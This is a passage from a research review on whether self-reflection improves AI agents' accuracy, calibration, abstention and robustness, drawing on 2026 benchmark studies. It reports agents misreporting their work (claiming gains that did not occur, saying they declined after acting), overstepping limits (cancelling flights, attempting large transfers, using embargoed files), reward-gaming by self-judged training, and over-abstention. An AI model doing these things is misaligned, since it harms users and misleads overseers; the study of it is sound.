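In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built agents for business tasks such as checking invoices, tested them on cases the models had made up, and revised them. Over 24 revisions by Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points per agent on the model's own tests, but by only 3.2 on hidden tests. The two scores moved in the same direction in 10 of the 11 revisions where both changed. In six other revisions, the score on the model's own tests rose while the hidden score stayed the same. The models' own tests were probably too easy. They typically had seven or eight cases, and 65% of all the agents that the various models built reached a near-perfect score on them.

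Harm can build up if nobody checks the agent's verdict. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise its work while a hidden simulation of users measured the results. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of them brought no gain or made things worse. When its own verdict decided which changes to keep, it kept them all and ended 19% below the best version it had reached. A stricter judge read the work and every change, but 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful. On a task where the same judge could tell from the work itself whether it met the requirements, the judge stopped mistaking stagnation for progress. This was a small pilot, but it fits the view that how well reflection works depends on whether errors can be checked.

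Adding more judges may not help either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Even when judges from three model families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. Training pushes a model much harder toward answers its judge will approve than a few rounds of reflection would, so this result is closer to a worst case.

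A score can mislead even when the scoring program has the correct answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a 9-billion-parameter model gained 14.5 points by revising its answers, but Chen and colleagues attribute only 0.8 of those points to changes from one readable answer to another. The rest came from answers that the program could not read the first time. When the researchers kept the model's reasoning as it was and forced it to end with an option letter both times, the gain fell to 5.3 points.

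### A recommended set of measures

Leaving aside calibration and abstention, which matter when an agent is unsure, a study of reflection should report:

- The number of answers kept, repaired, damaged and still wrong, with unreadable answers counted separately and a judge that the agent can't influence.
- The failure avoidance rate and the number of repeats, alongside the success rate on the same test cases.
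- The recovery rate after a first failure, compared with that of a plain retry.
- Irreversible errors in every trial, including those in tasks that end in success.
- Success in every one of k runs of the whole procedure, and success in at least one only where something can reliably pick out the successful run.
- The cost of each additional success compared with a plain retry.

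## Does reflection help an agent handle uncertainty?

Repair and damage rates measure mistakes after they happen. An unsure agent also has to judge how likely it is to be wrong before it acts, and decide whether to go ahead. The claim that reflection helps with uncertainty can mean that the agent states its confidence more accurately, makes better choices about when to act, ask or stop, or loses less when conditions get worse. An agent could improve in one of these ways without the others. For example, the shopping agent might correctly report only a 30% chance that it has found the right boots, but still buy them.

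### Measuring confidence and robustness

Suppose three agents each handle ten orders, fill six correctly and get four wrong. Before each purchase, they state how confident they are.

| Agent | Confidence on the six it gets right | Confidence on the four it gets wrong | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 1 | 0.29 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.01 |

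Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shopper decide which orders to check. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks an agent will get right from the ones it will get wrong. Agent B discriminates perfectly, but its average confidence is 91% while it succeeds only 60% of the time. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

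The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. For agent B it is (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²) / 10 ≈ 0.29. The score equals

calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a),

where a is the success rate and resolution measures how much the success rate differs between levels of confidence. An engineer with a record of agent B's past orders could correct its calibration by reading "95%" as certain success and "85%" as certain failure. No such correction would help agent A. Discrimination is therefore the more valuable of the two, and the harder one to add later.

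Robustness needs a comparison of two drops. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 72% to 60% when its tools become unreliable, and the same agent without reflection falls from 66% to 52%. The robustness effect of reflection is the drop without it minus the drop with it:

(66 − 52) − (72 − 60) = 2 points.

Reflection adds 8 points in bad conditions, but it also adds 6 in clean ones, so only 2 of the 8 points come from robustness.

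### Does reviewing the work improve confidence?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Reviewing finished work, a form of reflection, tended to produce estimates that were worse at distinguishing successes from failures than those made before the task, even though the agent had more information by then. These differences were not always significant.

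Prompting the agent to look for bugs produced the best calibration, but this is weak evidence for reflection, because anything that makes an overconfident agent less confident will improve its calibration. If an agent with a 22% success rate lowered its estimate from 77% to 50% on every task, its calibration error would fall from 0.30 to 0.08, even though it still couldn't tell which tasks it would get right.

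The wording of the question also matters. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, such as the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Each model's most predictive rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 to 10.1 AUROC points, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings. Because the study only compared ways of asking a model about its work, it doesn't show whether a model that reflects does better than one that doesn't.

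### Abstaining on single questions

Bhattacharyya and colleagues did make that comparison in a further experiment. They gave six models hard questions under different instructions. In one version the model had to answer, and in another it could abstain. In the others it could also abstain, but first had to reflect on its confidence, the effort required, its ability, or all three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the questions each model answered.

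| Model | Must answer | May abstain | Confidence first | Effort first | Ability first | All three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
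| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 29.3 |

The effect of reflection is the difference from the "may abstain" column. Reflection with all three questions added about 9 points for Claude and DeepSeek and between 0.3 and 1.9 points for the other four models. For GPT, the option to abstain alone added 6.3 points, and reflection added at most one more point.

A model can raise this kind of accuracy just by answering fewer questions, so the researchers also scored the abstentions. Precision is the share of abstentions on questions the model would have got wrong, and recall is the share of those questions on which it abstained. The F1 score combines them as

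F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Reflecting on effort raised Claude's F1 from 0.32 to 0.59, but a higher F1 may only mean that the model abstains more. On questions this hard, a model that never answered would score 0.84.

Claude, however, seems to have been selective about when to abstain. If its answers were otherwise the same as when it had to answer, the published figures imply that it abstained on about 15% of the questions without reflection and 33% after reflecting on effort. About 95% of its abstentions would then have been justified in both cases, compared with 72% if it had abstained at random. Reflection on effort apparently led Claude to abstain about twice as often without choosing less well. The figures for reflection on all three qualities don't fit the assumption that its other answers stayed the same, so some of the gain there may have come from better answers.

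Gemini almost never abstained, whatever the prompt. The ratings it gave in advance became more informative when it reflected on effort and ability as well as confidence, but it hardly used them. An agent may need a rule for what to do when its rating is low.

This is the clearest evidence that reflection can improve abstention, but it comes from single questions. The models had no tools to check their answers and could do no harm by answering. The experiment also had no control in which the models wrote extra text without reflecting, so the extra writing may account for part of the gain.

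### Tying the diagnosis to an action

An agent might handle uncertainty better if it responded differently depending on why it was unsure. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested this in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, using forecasts of armed conflict. A model received 60 days of evidence and predicted whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. The 310 cases came from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine, and the violence escalated in 65 of them.

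All the versions received the same evidence. In the full version, the model chose one of seven descriptions of its situation, and a fixed rule matched each description to a response. If the sources disagreed, the model compared them one by one. If the conflict looked unlike past ones, it reconsidered its starting assumptions for the region. If it was confident, it stopped. Other versions left out parts of this procedure. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, based on the majority of three runs. The last two columns are calculated from the F1 and recall that Nemkova and Indukuri report.

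| Version | F1 | Escalations predicted (of 65) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, no reflection | 0.278 | 25 | 90 |
| Reflection without set questions | 0.297 | 33 | 124 |
| Generic reflection with five set questions | 0.296 | 33 | 125 |
| The same, with the list of descriptions but one response for all | 0.304 | 33 | 119 |
| Different responses, chosen at random | 0.338 | 38 | 122 |
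| Different responses, matched to the diagnosis | 0.379 | 44 | 123 |

With generic reflection, the model correctly predicted eight more escalations than with a single forecast but raised 35 more false alarms, so reflection seems mainly to have made it more likely to predict escalation. Always predicting escalation would score 0.347, better than every version except the last. Matching the response to the diagnosis looks more useful, since the model then correctly predicted 11 more escalations than with generic reflection and raised about the same number of false alarms.

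However, the key differences were not significant, either between random responses and generic reflection (p = 0.497) or between matched and random responses (p = 0.714). The matched version's 0.075 lead over the version with the list but only one response was not significant either. The 95% interval for its lead over a single forecast excludes zero (0.020 to 0.185), but a paired test of right and wrong forecasts was not significant (p = 0.202). Matching responses did bring a significant gain in single runs with GPT-4o (p = 0.025). With Llama, most of the improvement came from Myanmar and Ukraine, and results for 12 other countries were mixed. Nemkova and Indukuri call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

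The paper's confidence data are more discouraging than its discussion of them suggests. After a statistical correction for calibration, every version had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166. About 21% of the conflicts escalated, so a forecaster who gave every conflict a 21% chance of escalating would also score 0.166 (0.21 × 0.79). The model's corrected confidence therefore carried almost no information about which conflicts would escalate, and no form of reflection changed that.

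### Agents that see the problem and carry on

An agent with tools may have to decide whether to abstain at any step, and a bad decision can change something in the world. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single detail of the request, the tools or the data is different and makes acting wrong or unjustified, so the agent should refuse or ask. In one pair, for example, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a law. In the second version of the task, the file still gives the year as 2024, but the official register lists the approved version as from 2025.

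Each pair has one task where the agent should act and one where it should abstain, and the agent passes only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can't expect more than 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain. The newer GPT-6 and Claude Fable generations weren't tested and may do better.

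In the most worrying failures, the agent took an irreversible action but claimed to have held back. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which it should have abstained, the agent acted and then told the user that it had declined or stopped. In one task, the user asked for a flight change but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the traveller without a flight. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million from an account holding $4,825.33, and the transfers failed only because the balance was too low.

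In some of the tasks, the problem came to light only while the agent was working. Liu and colleagues checked when it first appeared in what the agent had read. In 74% of the failures, the agent had already seen the problem and proceeded anyway, so late discovery was not the main cause. In 23% it never came across the problem, and in only 3% did it act before the problem was visible. GPT-5.4, for instance, remarked that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote the analysis anyway.

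Reflection might therefore help, because an agent that pauses before acting could use information it already has. But GPT-5.4 had already stated the problem, so writing it down is evidently not enough unless the note changes the agent's next action.

### More careful or just more reluctant?

The closest *AgentAbstain* comes to testing a reflection step is an experiment that added a cautionary instruction to the prompts of three models. The mild version was one sentence saying that the agent may ask or decline if something is unclear. The strong version told the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable before acting, and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

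An agent might do better on the abstain tasks by recognizing problems or simply by refusing more. To separate these, the researchers calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of abstain tasks on which the agent abstains, F is the share of act tasks on which it abstains, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. An agent that refuses more often across the board raises both terms, so d′ stays about the same. It rises only if the agent gets better at telling the two kinds of task apart. The middle columns give percentages.

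| Model | Added instruction | Act tasks right | Abstain tasks right | Both right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 1.49 |
| | Mild | 86.8 | 65.5 | 55.6 | 1.72 |
| | Strong | 84.7 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9 | 43.0 | 36.9 | 1.32 |
| | Mild | 80.5 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 1.35 |
| | Strong | 87.6 | 67.0 | 58.2 | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1 | 79.0 | 59.1 | 1.73 |
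| | Mild | 65.9 | 87.7 | 55.5 | 1.79 |
| | Strong | 56.4 | 92.9 | 51.2 | 1.77 |

The strong instruction helped the two models that had abstained too rarely, making them more willing to abstain and better at telling when they should. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score above 59.5%, the best in the main comparison of 17 models. The same instruction made Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, perform worse. Claude abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%, and its ability to tell when to abstain (d′) barely changed.

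These gains came from a better first prompt, not from a separate step in which the agent examined its work. The researchers also wrote the strong instruction knowing what kinds of problem were in the test. Any trial of reflection on these tasks should therefore give two versions of the agent the same instruction, and have only one stop before its first irreversible action to write down what might be wrong. Nobody has run that experiment, so we don't yet know whether the pause adds anything to the instruction.

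### Asking the agent to think again

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing reflection. They gave a GPT-5.5 agent tasks they had altered so that it could not properly complete them. One asked it to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. In a set of 64 such command-line tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4%). Only 26 (40.6%) also ended with the agent stopping in the required way, giving the right reason and not making up a result. Strict scoring explains part of that gap, but the gap also fits the pattern in *AgentAbstain*.

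After the agent had finished, the researchers put a single neutral challenge to it, asking it to reconsider. In simulated customer service for a shop, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgements about whether the task was feasible and reversed only 2.5% of its right ones. By the break-even formula for reflection, a second look with those rates pays off until about 96% of the first judgements are right:

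0.579 / (0.579 + 0.025) ≈ 0.96.

That is an impressive result for so little extra work, but the researchers didn't test whether a fresh judgement without the challenge would have been as good. The agent could also pick up new evidence between its two judgements, which might explain some of the improvement. In the command-line tasks, the challenge didn't repair any runs. Of the runs that had counted as abstentions before the challenge, 13.1% failed after it, but the challenge didn't necessarily cause all of these failures, because the later judgement had to meet a stricter standard.

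Chen and colleagues also had a program search for better harnesses, changing the prompts and control flow but not the model. Their results show that an agent can get better at judging whether tasks are feasible and still act poorly. One search rewarded only correct abstention. On new customer-service tasks, the harness it selected raised the AUROC of the agent's stated beliefs about feasibility from 0.63 to 0.86. Its Brier score improved from 0.318 to 0.227, where always saying 50% would score 0.25. But the agent still abstained correctly on only 25% of the blocked tasks, and its success on the feasible ones fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A harness selected for both correct abstention and success on feasible tasks had almost the same AUROC (0.83) and kept success at 59.4%, so the agent's confidence alone would have given little basis for choosing between the two harnesses. Each result comes from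 one run of 32 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Choosing whether to act, search or ask

Another approach takes the decision away from the agent. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a small trained model called SURE-Act looks at the conversation before each turn and chooses whether the agent should ask the user, search, make a reversible change or commit to an irreversible one. To train it, the researchers copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted type of action from each, and let the agent finish the task. They scored each outcome as

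success − λ × cost − η × critical error,

where λ and η are fixed weights and a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization.

SURE-Act does not write a diagnosis, so its results provide little direct evidence about reflection. But the researchers also tested simpler ways to choose the action, including prompting a language model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Compared with a baseline of always taking the best single type of action, the plain prompt scored 0.0016 lower and the step-by-step prompt scored 0.0250 lower, so writing out reasoning before the decision made the choices worse. Always searching, which requires no reasoning, also beat the step-by-step prompt, scoring 0.0073 below the baseline. Always asking the user scored 0.1648 below the baseline, so asking is not a safe default.

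These scores are shaky because the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points when the researchers repeated their labelling three times. Reasoning step by step about what to do next also differs somewhat from examining one's own work. Even so, this is one of the few comparisons of agents' choices with and without written deliberation beforehand, and it does not support the idea that thinking longer improves those choices.

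Frequent intervention by SURE-Act, a controller designed to make agents step back at the right moment, also did harm. When it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, the overall score fell by 0.071. When it handed back control after making the same choice three times in a row, it intervened at 23% of decision points and the score rose by 0.034. On unfamiliar types of task, average gains ranged from 0.022 to 0.058 across three sizes of agent, but for two of the sizes, the uncertainty interval that accounts for related tasks includes zero. Liu and colleagues could not show that SURE-Act's choices worked better than a fixed schedule of actions with about as many interventions. Although average scores rose, the critical errors SURE-Act was meant to prevent became more common in every evaluation of the final system that reported them.

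### Does reflection soften the fall?

Evidence on robustness is thinner still. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta compared an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting with a Reflexion version of the same agent, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks included booking flights and handling support tickets. Rewording the instructions, adding irrelevant details and correcting the request midway cut the plain agent's success rate from 97.5% to 90.0% and the reflective agent's from 96.3% to 86.3%. The robustness effect was

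7.5 − 10.0 = −2.5 points,

so reflection appeared to make the agent more fragile. Gupta suggests that it may amplify the effect of faults.

These results are too weak to support that claim. Each percentage comes from 80 runs on the same 20 tasks. The plain agent went from 78 successes to 72 and the reflective one from 77 to 69, so the reflective agent lost only two more successes than the plain one. Gupta also reports the same two drops for tool faults as for rewording, so it isn't clear which condition they describe. After a fault, the plain agent recovered in 38 of 47 cases and the reflective agent in 35 of 52, a larger gap but one that chance could easily produce. Both agents succeeded in over 96% of runs in clean conditions, so reflection had very little room to improve them there.

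*Agent-Reflex* reports larger differences, between two agents that both reflect. One is an 8-billion-parameter model using Reflexion, and the other is a model of the same size trained to reflect as it acts. On one of two sets of tasks, noise in the tools' replies lowered the Reflexion agent's score from 34.5% to 17.2% and the trained agent's from 62.1% to 38.4%. The trained agent lost more points (23.7 against 17.3) but kept a larger share of its original score (62% against 50%), so which agent is more robust depends on which measure is used.

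Both agents reflect, so that comparison can't show what reflection itself adds. Gupta's comparison does include an agent without reflection in both clean and degraded conditions, but it is far too small. If results varied as much as in the invented comparison of 200 orders, and varied independently in the two conditions, a study would need about 370 tasks to reliably detect a robustness effect of 10 points and about 9,300 to detect one of 2 points.

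## What simulated tasks can and cannot show

Most of the evidence about reflection in agents comes from simulated shops, households and software projects. A simulation lets a researcher start both versions of the shopping agent with the same stock and prices, whereas in a real shop the last pair of boots in size 42 may sell while the agent is still reading. The researcher also knows which boots are right, can plant a fault such as an outdated stock page, and can repeat the same order a hundred times. If the two versions differ only in the reflection step, and one fills more orders over many runs, the step caused the difference.

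That conclusion holds in simulation. Real use differs in several ways, some of which make simulated results overstate the benefits of reflection and others understate them.

### An early on/off test

In *Metacognition is all you need?*, Toy, Tabor and MacAdam (2024) switched reflection on and off in simulated characters, most of them run by the small model Mistral 7B. The scenarios included a Christmas party, a murder mystery and a zombie attack. With the "metacognition" module on, a character periodically scored its progress toward its goal and wrote down a reason for the score. If progress was poor, it asked itself how to do better and stored the answer as a memory for later decisions. Toy and colleagues ran each scenario three times for 1,000 steps with different modules on, and the metacognition module performed best.

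A language model judged the characters on five criteria: how believable their conversations were, whether they learned, whether they reached their own goals, whether they turned observations into higher-level thoughts, and how the scenario ended. Only the criteria on goals and the ending measure success at a task. The module is designed to produce higher-level thoughts, so scoring characters on them comes close to checking whether the module was on. Even if the module caused the higher scores, the characters may not have made fewer mistakes.

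### Failures that leave something behind

A simulation resets after a failed trial, so the agent can try the same task again. A real shopper who receives the wrong boots has less money and a parcel to return, and the right pair may have sold out. A lesson written after a failure is of little use if the agent doesn't get a second trial.

In the WebShop experiment by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano filled 16 more orders per hundred with Reflexion than with plain retries. If only a quarter of the failed orders could be restarted, and those orders were typical, the lead would shrink to 4. Simulations that let agents restart every failed task therefore overstate the value of both reflection and plain retries, since both depend on restarting. When an agent gets only a few retries, reflection may even have a larger advantage over plain retries, as in ALFWorld, where reflection's lead shrank in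 the later trials.

Most simulations understate the benefit of reflecting before an action. A wrong purchase, for example, results in only one failed trial, so an agent gets no more credit for preventing it than for correcting it on the next trial. In real use, preventing the mistake also avoids the harm it would cause.

Methods such as Rollback-Induced Reflection also need actions that the harness can undo. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 355,942 actions by coding agents in real developers' projects. They found that 1,148 (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. This is only a rough guide to how often agents take actions that can't be undone, because the pattern can include harmless commands, such as deleting a temporary folder, and miss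 ordinary-looking ones, such as sending a message that can't be taken back. Mistakes in coding are also unusually easy to undo because developers keep old versions of their files, a protection that agents don't have when they cancel flights, as some did in *AgentAbstain*.

### Nobody announces success

Simulations often report whether a trial succeeded, but in real use an agent can fail without producing an error message. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 107 agent sessions with several kinds of check. At least one check flagged a problem in 55 sessions, but the execution check flagged only 6. A harness that checked only for execution errors would have missed 89% of the flagged sessions.

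Users give indirect signals of failure. They repeated their request in the next message after 51.5% of failed turns, compared with 12.6% of successful ones. An agent that reflected whenever a user repeated a request would therefore miss nearly half of its failures. If one turn in five failed, about half of the repeated requests would follow a success, so the agent would also reopen many right answers.

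When a simulation tells agents whether they have succeeded, its results overstate how well reflection would work in use, but they can also understate one possible benefit. Because every agent is told when it fails, a reflective agent gets no credit for noticing a failure by itself. That benefit may well be small, since some of the agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues greatly overestimated their success.

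### Simulated customers and real ones

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, a language model plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the same customers on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customers. It completed more when most of the general-purpose models played them, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable models.

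The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might only ask for help with a return. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulators.

| Share of the customer's turns (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
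| Switching to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

These differences could bias a test of reflection either way. A simulated customer who supplies everything at the start leaves fewer misunderstandings to repair, so the test would understate the value of reflection. But if the customer never loses patience, the agent can stop to ask more questions without annoying them, and the test would overstate that value. A customer who politely tries something else when the agent makes a mistake, instead of complaining, also deprives the agent of feedback. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare agents with and without reflection, so the net effect is unknown.

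The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a wider spread than most of the differences between reflection and plain retrying.

They then gave 18 of the tasks to people. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed in five simulated runs to those it always completed, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the differences at some levels of difficulty were larger and went in both directions. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time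 on tasks it had completed in three runs out of five. Chance probably explains part of the first result. An agent with a 30% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so the tasks it failed in every run will include some that it can sometimes complete.

Real customers also differ from one another. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks from speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% from speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. A reflection step tuned on one simulated customer could help some of these people and not others.

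Zhou and colleagues also found that τ-bench's automatic check, which examines the final state of the database, had little relation to people's judgments. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, people rated conversations as successful about equally often whether they passed or failed the check. People's judgments are also imperfect, because a customer can't see the database and may believe a refund went through when it didn't. But an agent that writes lessons from the check's results could learn things that no customer cares about.

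Making the simulator more realistic isn't easy. When the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more humanlike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. For reflection, this would mean checking whether the reflective agent and one that simply retries rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

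### When the grader is wrong

The main advantage of a simulation is that the researcher knows the right answer, but audits in 2026 found that many answers treated as right were wrong. *Veritas* (2026) tested graders by giving them results of known quality. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated the share of broken tasks in a popular coding test.

| Benchmark | Defect | Source |
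|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 tasks accept a wrong result or reject a right one | *Veritas* |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 tasks give full marks to a reference solution with one piece removed | *Veritas* |
| MCP-Atlas | 72 of 500 tasks get different verdicts on identical input | *Veritas* |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 66 tasks accept a corrupted output | *Veritas* |
| SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% of tasks are broken | OpenAI |
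| τ-bench, airline tasks | 24 of the original 50 tasks contain errors | Rabanser and colleagues |

These may not be isolated cases. The research group Epoch AI reviewed more benchmarks in October 2026. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

If the grader makes the same mistakes with both versions of an agent, the difference between them shrinks. Suppose it accepts a share α of wrong results and rejects a share β of right ones. An agent with true success rate a then scores a(1 − β) + (1 − a)α, so a true difference Δ between two agents appears as

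(1 − α − β)Δ.

If both error rates are 10%, a true gain of 6 points appears as 4.8 points, and the researcher needs over 50% more tasks to detect it. Such errors make the effect of reflection look smaller than it is, whether that effect is good or bad.

Simulated tasks can overstate the benefit of reflection if the agent learns from the grader's feedback. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts a task as faulty if the agent would have to guess or reverse-engineer the test to pass it. For example, the tests may require a function with a name that the instructions never mention. An agent that sees the failed test can write down the name and pass on its next trial, while an agent that simply retries has to guess. Reflection would then appear to have corrected an error, even though the change would not help a user who never asked for that name.

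Before concluding that reflection fixed an agent's errors, researchers should inspect the recorded failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) provides a method for this and applies it to 150 recorded failures. The method first sorts them into agent failures, grader mistakes, broken tasks and cases with insufficient evidence, then diagnoses only the agent failures. Researchers testing reflection should also check a sample of recorded successes, because an audit of failures can't find bad work that the grader passed.

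### Tests the agent has met before

A model may have read a test's tasks or solutions during training. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes this as one of the problems with SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026. If the model remembers the solutions, its first attempts will mostly succeed, leaving few errors for reflection to repair. The test then understates what reflection could do on new tasks. But if the model recalls a solution only on its second look, a correction that came from memory will be mistaken for a benefit of reflection. Comparing reflection with a plain retry controls for part of this, since both draw on the same memory, but a written diagnosis might prompt recall better.

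Readers often can't check how researchers ran the agents. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks for how fully they described their runs. They averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older kinds of test. None of the eight disclosed what the models cost to run, so readers can't compare methods on equal budgets. Ghaderi did the scoring alone, so the exact averages are less certain than the finding that these papers left out costs.

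### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Simulation works well for repeating tasks under controlled changes, and Rabanser and colleagues used it this way. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. Each agent did every task five times, and also faced reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed with 20% probability.

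Besides consistency, robustness and predictability, they measured safety, meaning how often an agent broke its rules and how much harm that did. They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average this over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

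Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Most agents already handled broken tools well, so they had little room to improve there, but many still struggled when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The heading on the project's updated web page, *Key Findings*, is "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", which is slightly stronger than the paper's mixed results support.

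The agents stated their confidence when the researchers asked them to assess their finished work. This is a narrow form of reflection, and the results suggest that newer models are better at estimating how often they fail, but not always better at identifying which tasks they failed. That limits how well an agent can choose which results to recheck. The study didn't compare agents with and without reflection, so it doesn't show whether reflection would have made them more reliable.

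### What agents do in real work

Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that benchmark tasks tend to be well-defined and self-contained, and that even high scores on tests based on paid work would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. If reflection works best where errors are easy to check, these benchmarks overstate its value for more open-ended work. But they could understate it if agents make more mistakes in real work and so have more to correct.

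Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading them by the standards it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task in the November 2026 round. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

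In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, which suggests that a separate reflection step might help. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so the same model may be a poor judge of whether reflection has helped.

One such review went wrong in the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had noticed the failures but blamed the wrong cause, and there was no automatic grader to correct it.

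Epoch AI's EBR-bench also tests whether models learn from repeated attempts, by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, over and over. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience. The benchmark covers only one game, and newer models have come out since, but it is a better test of lasting lessons than a few retries at the same order.

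### What agents report about their own work

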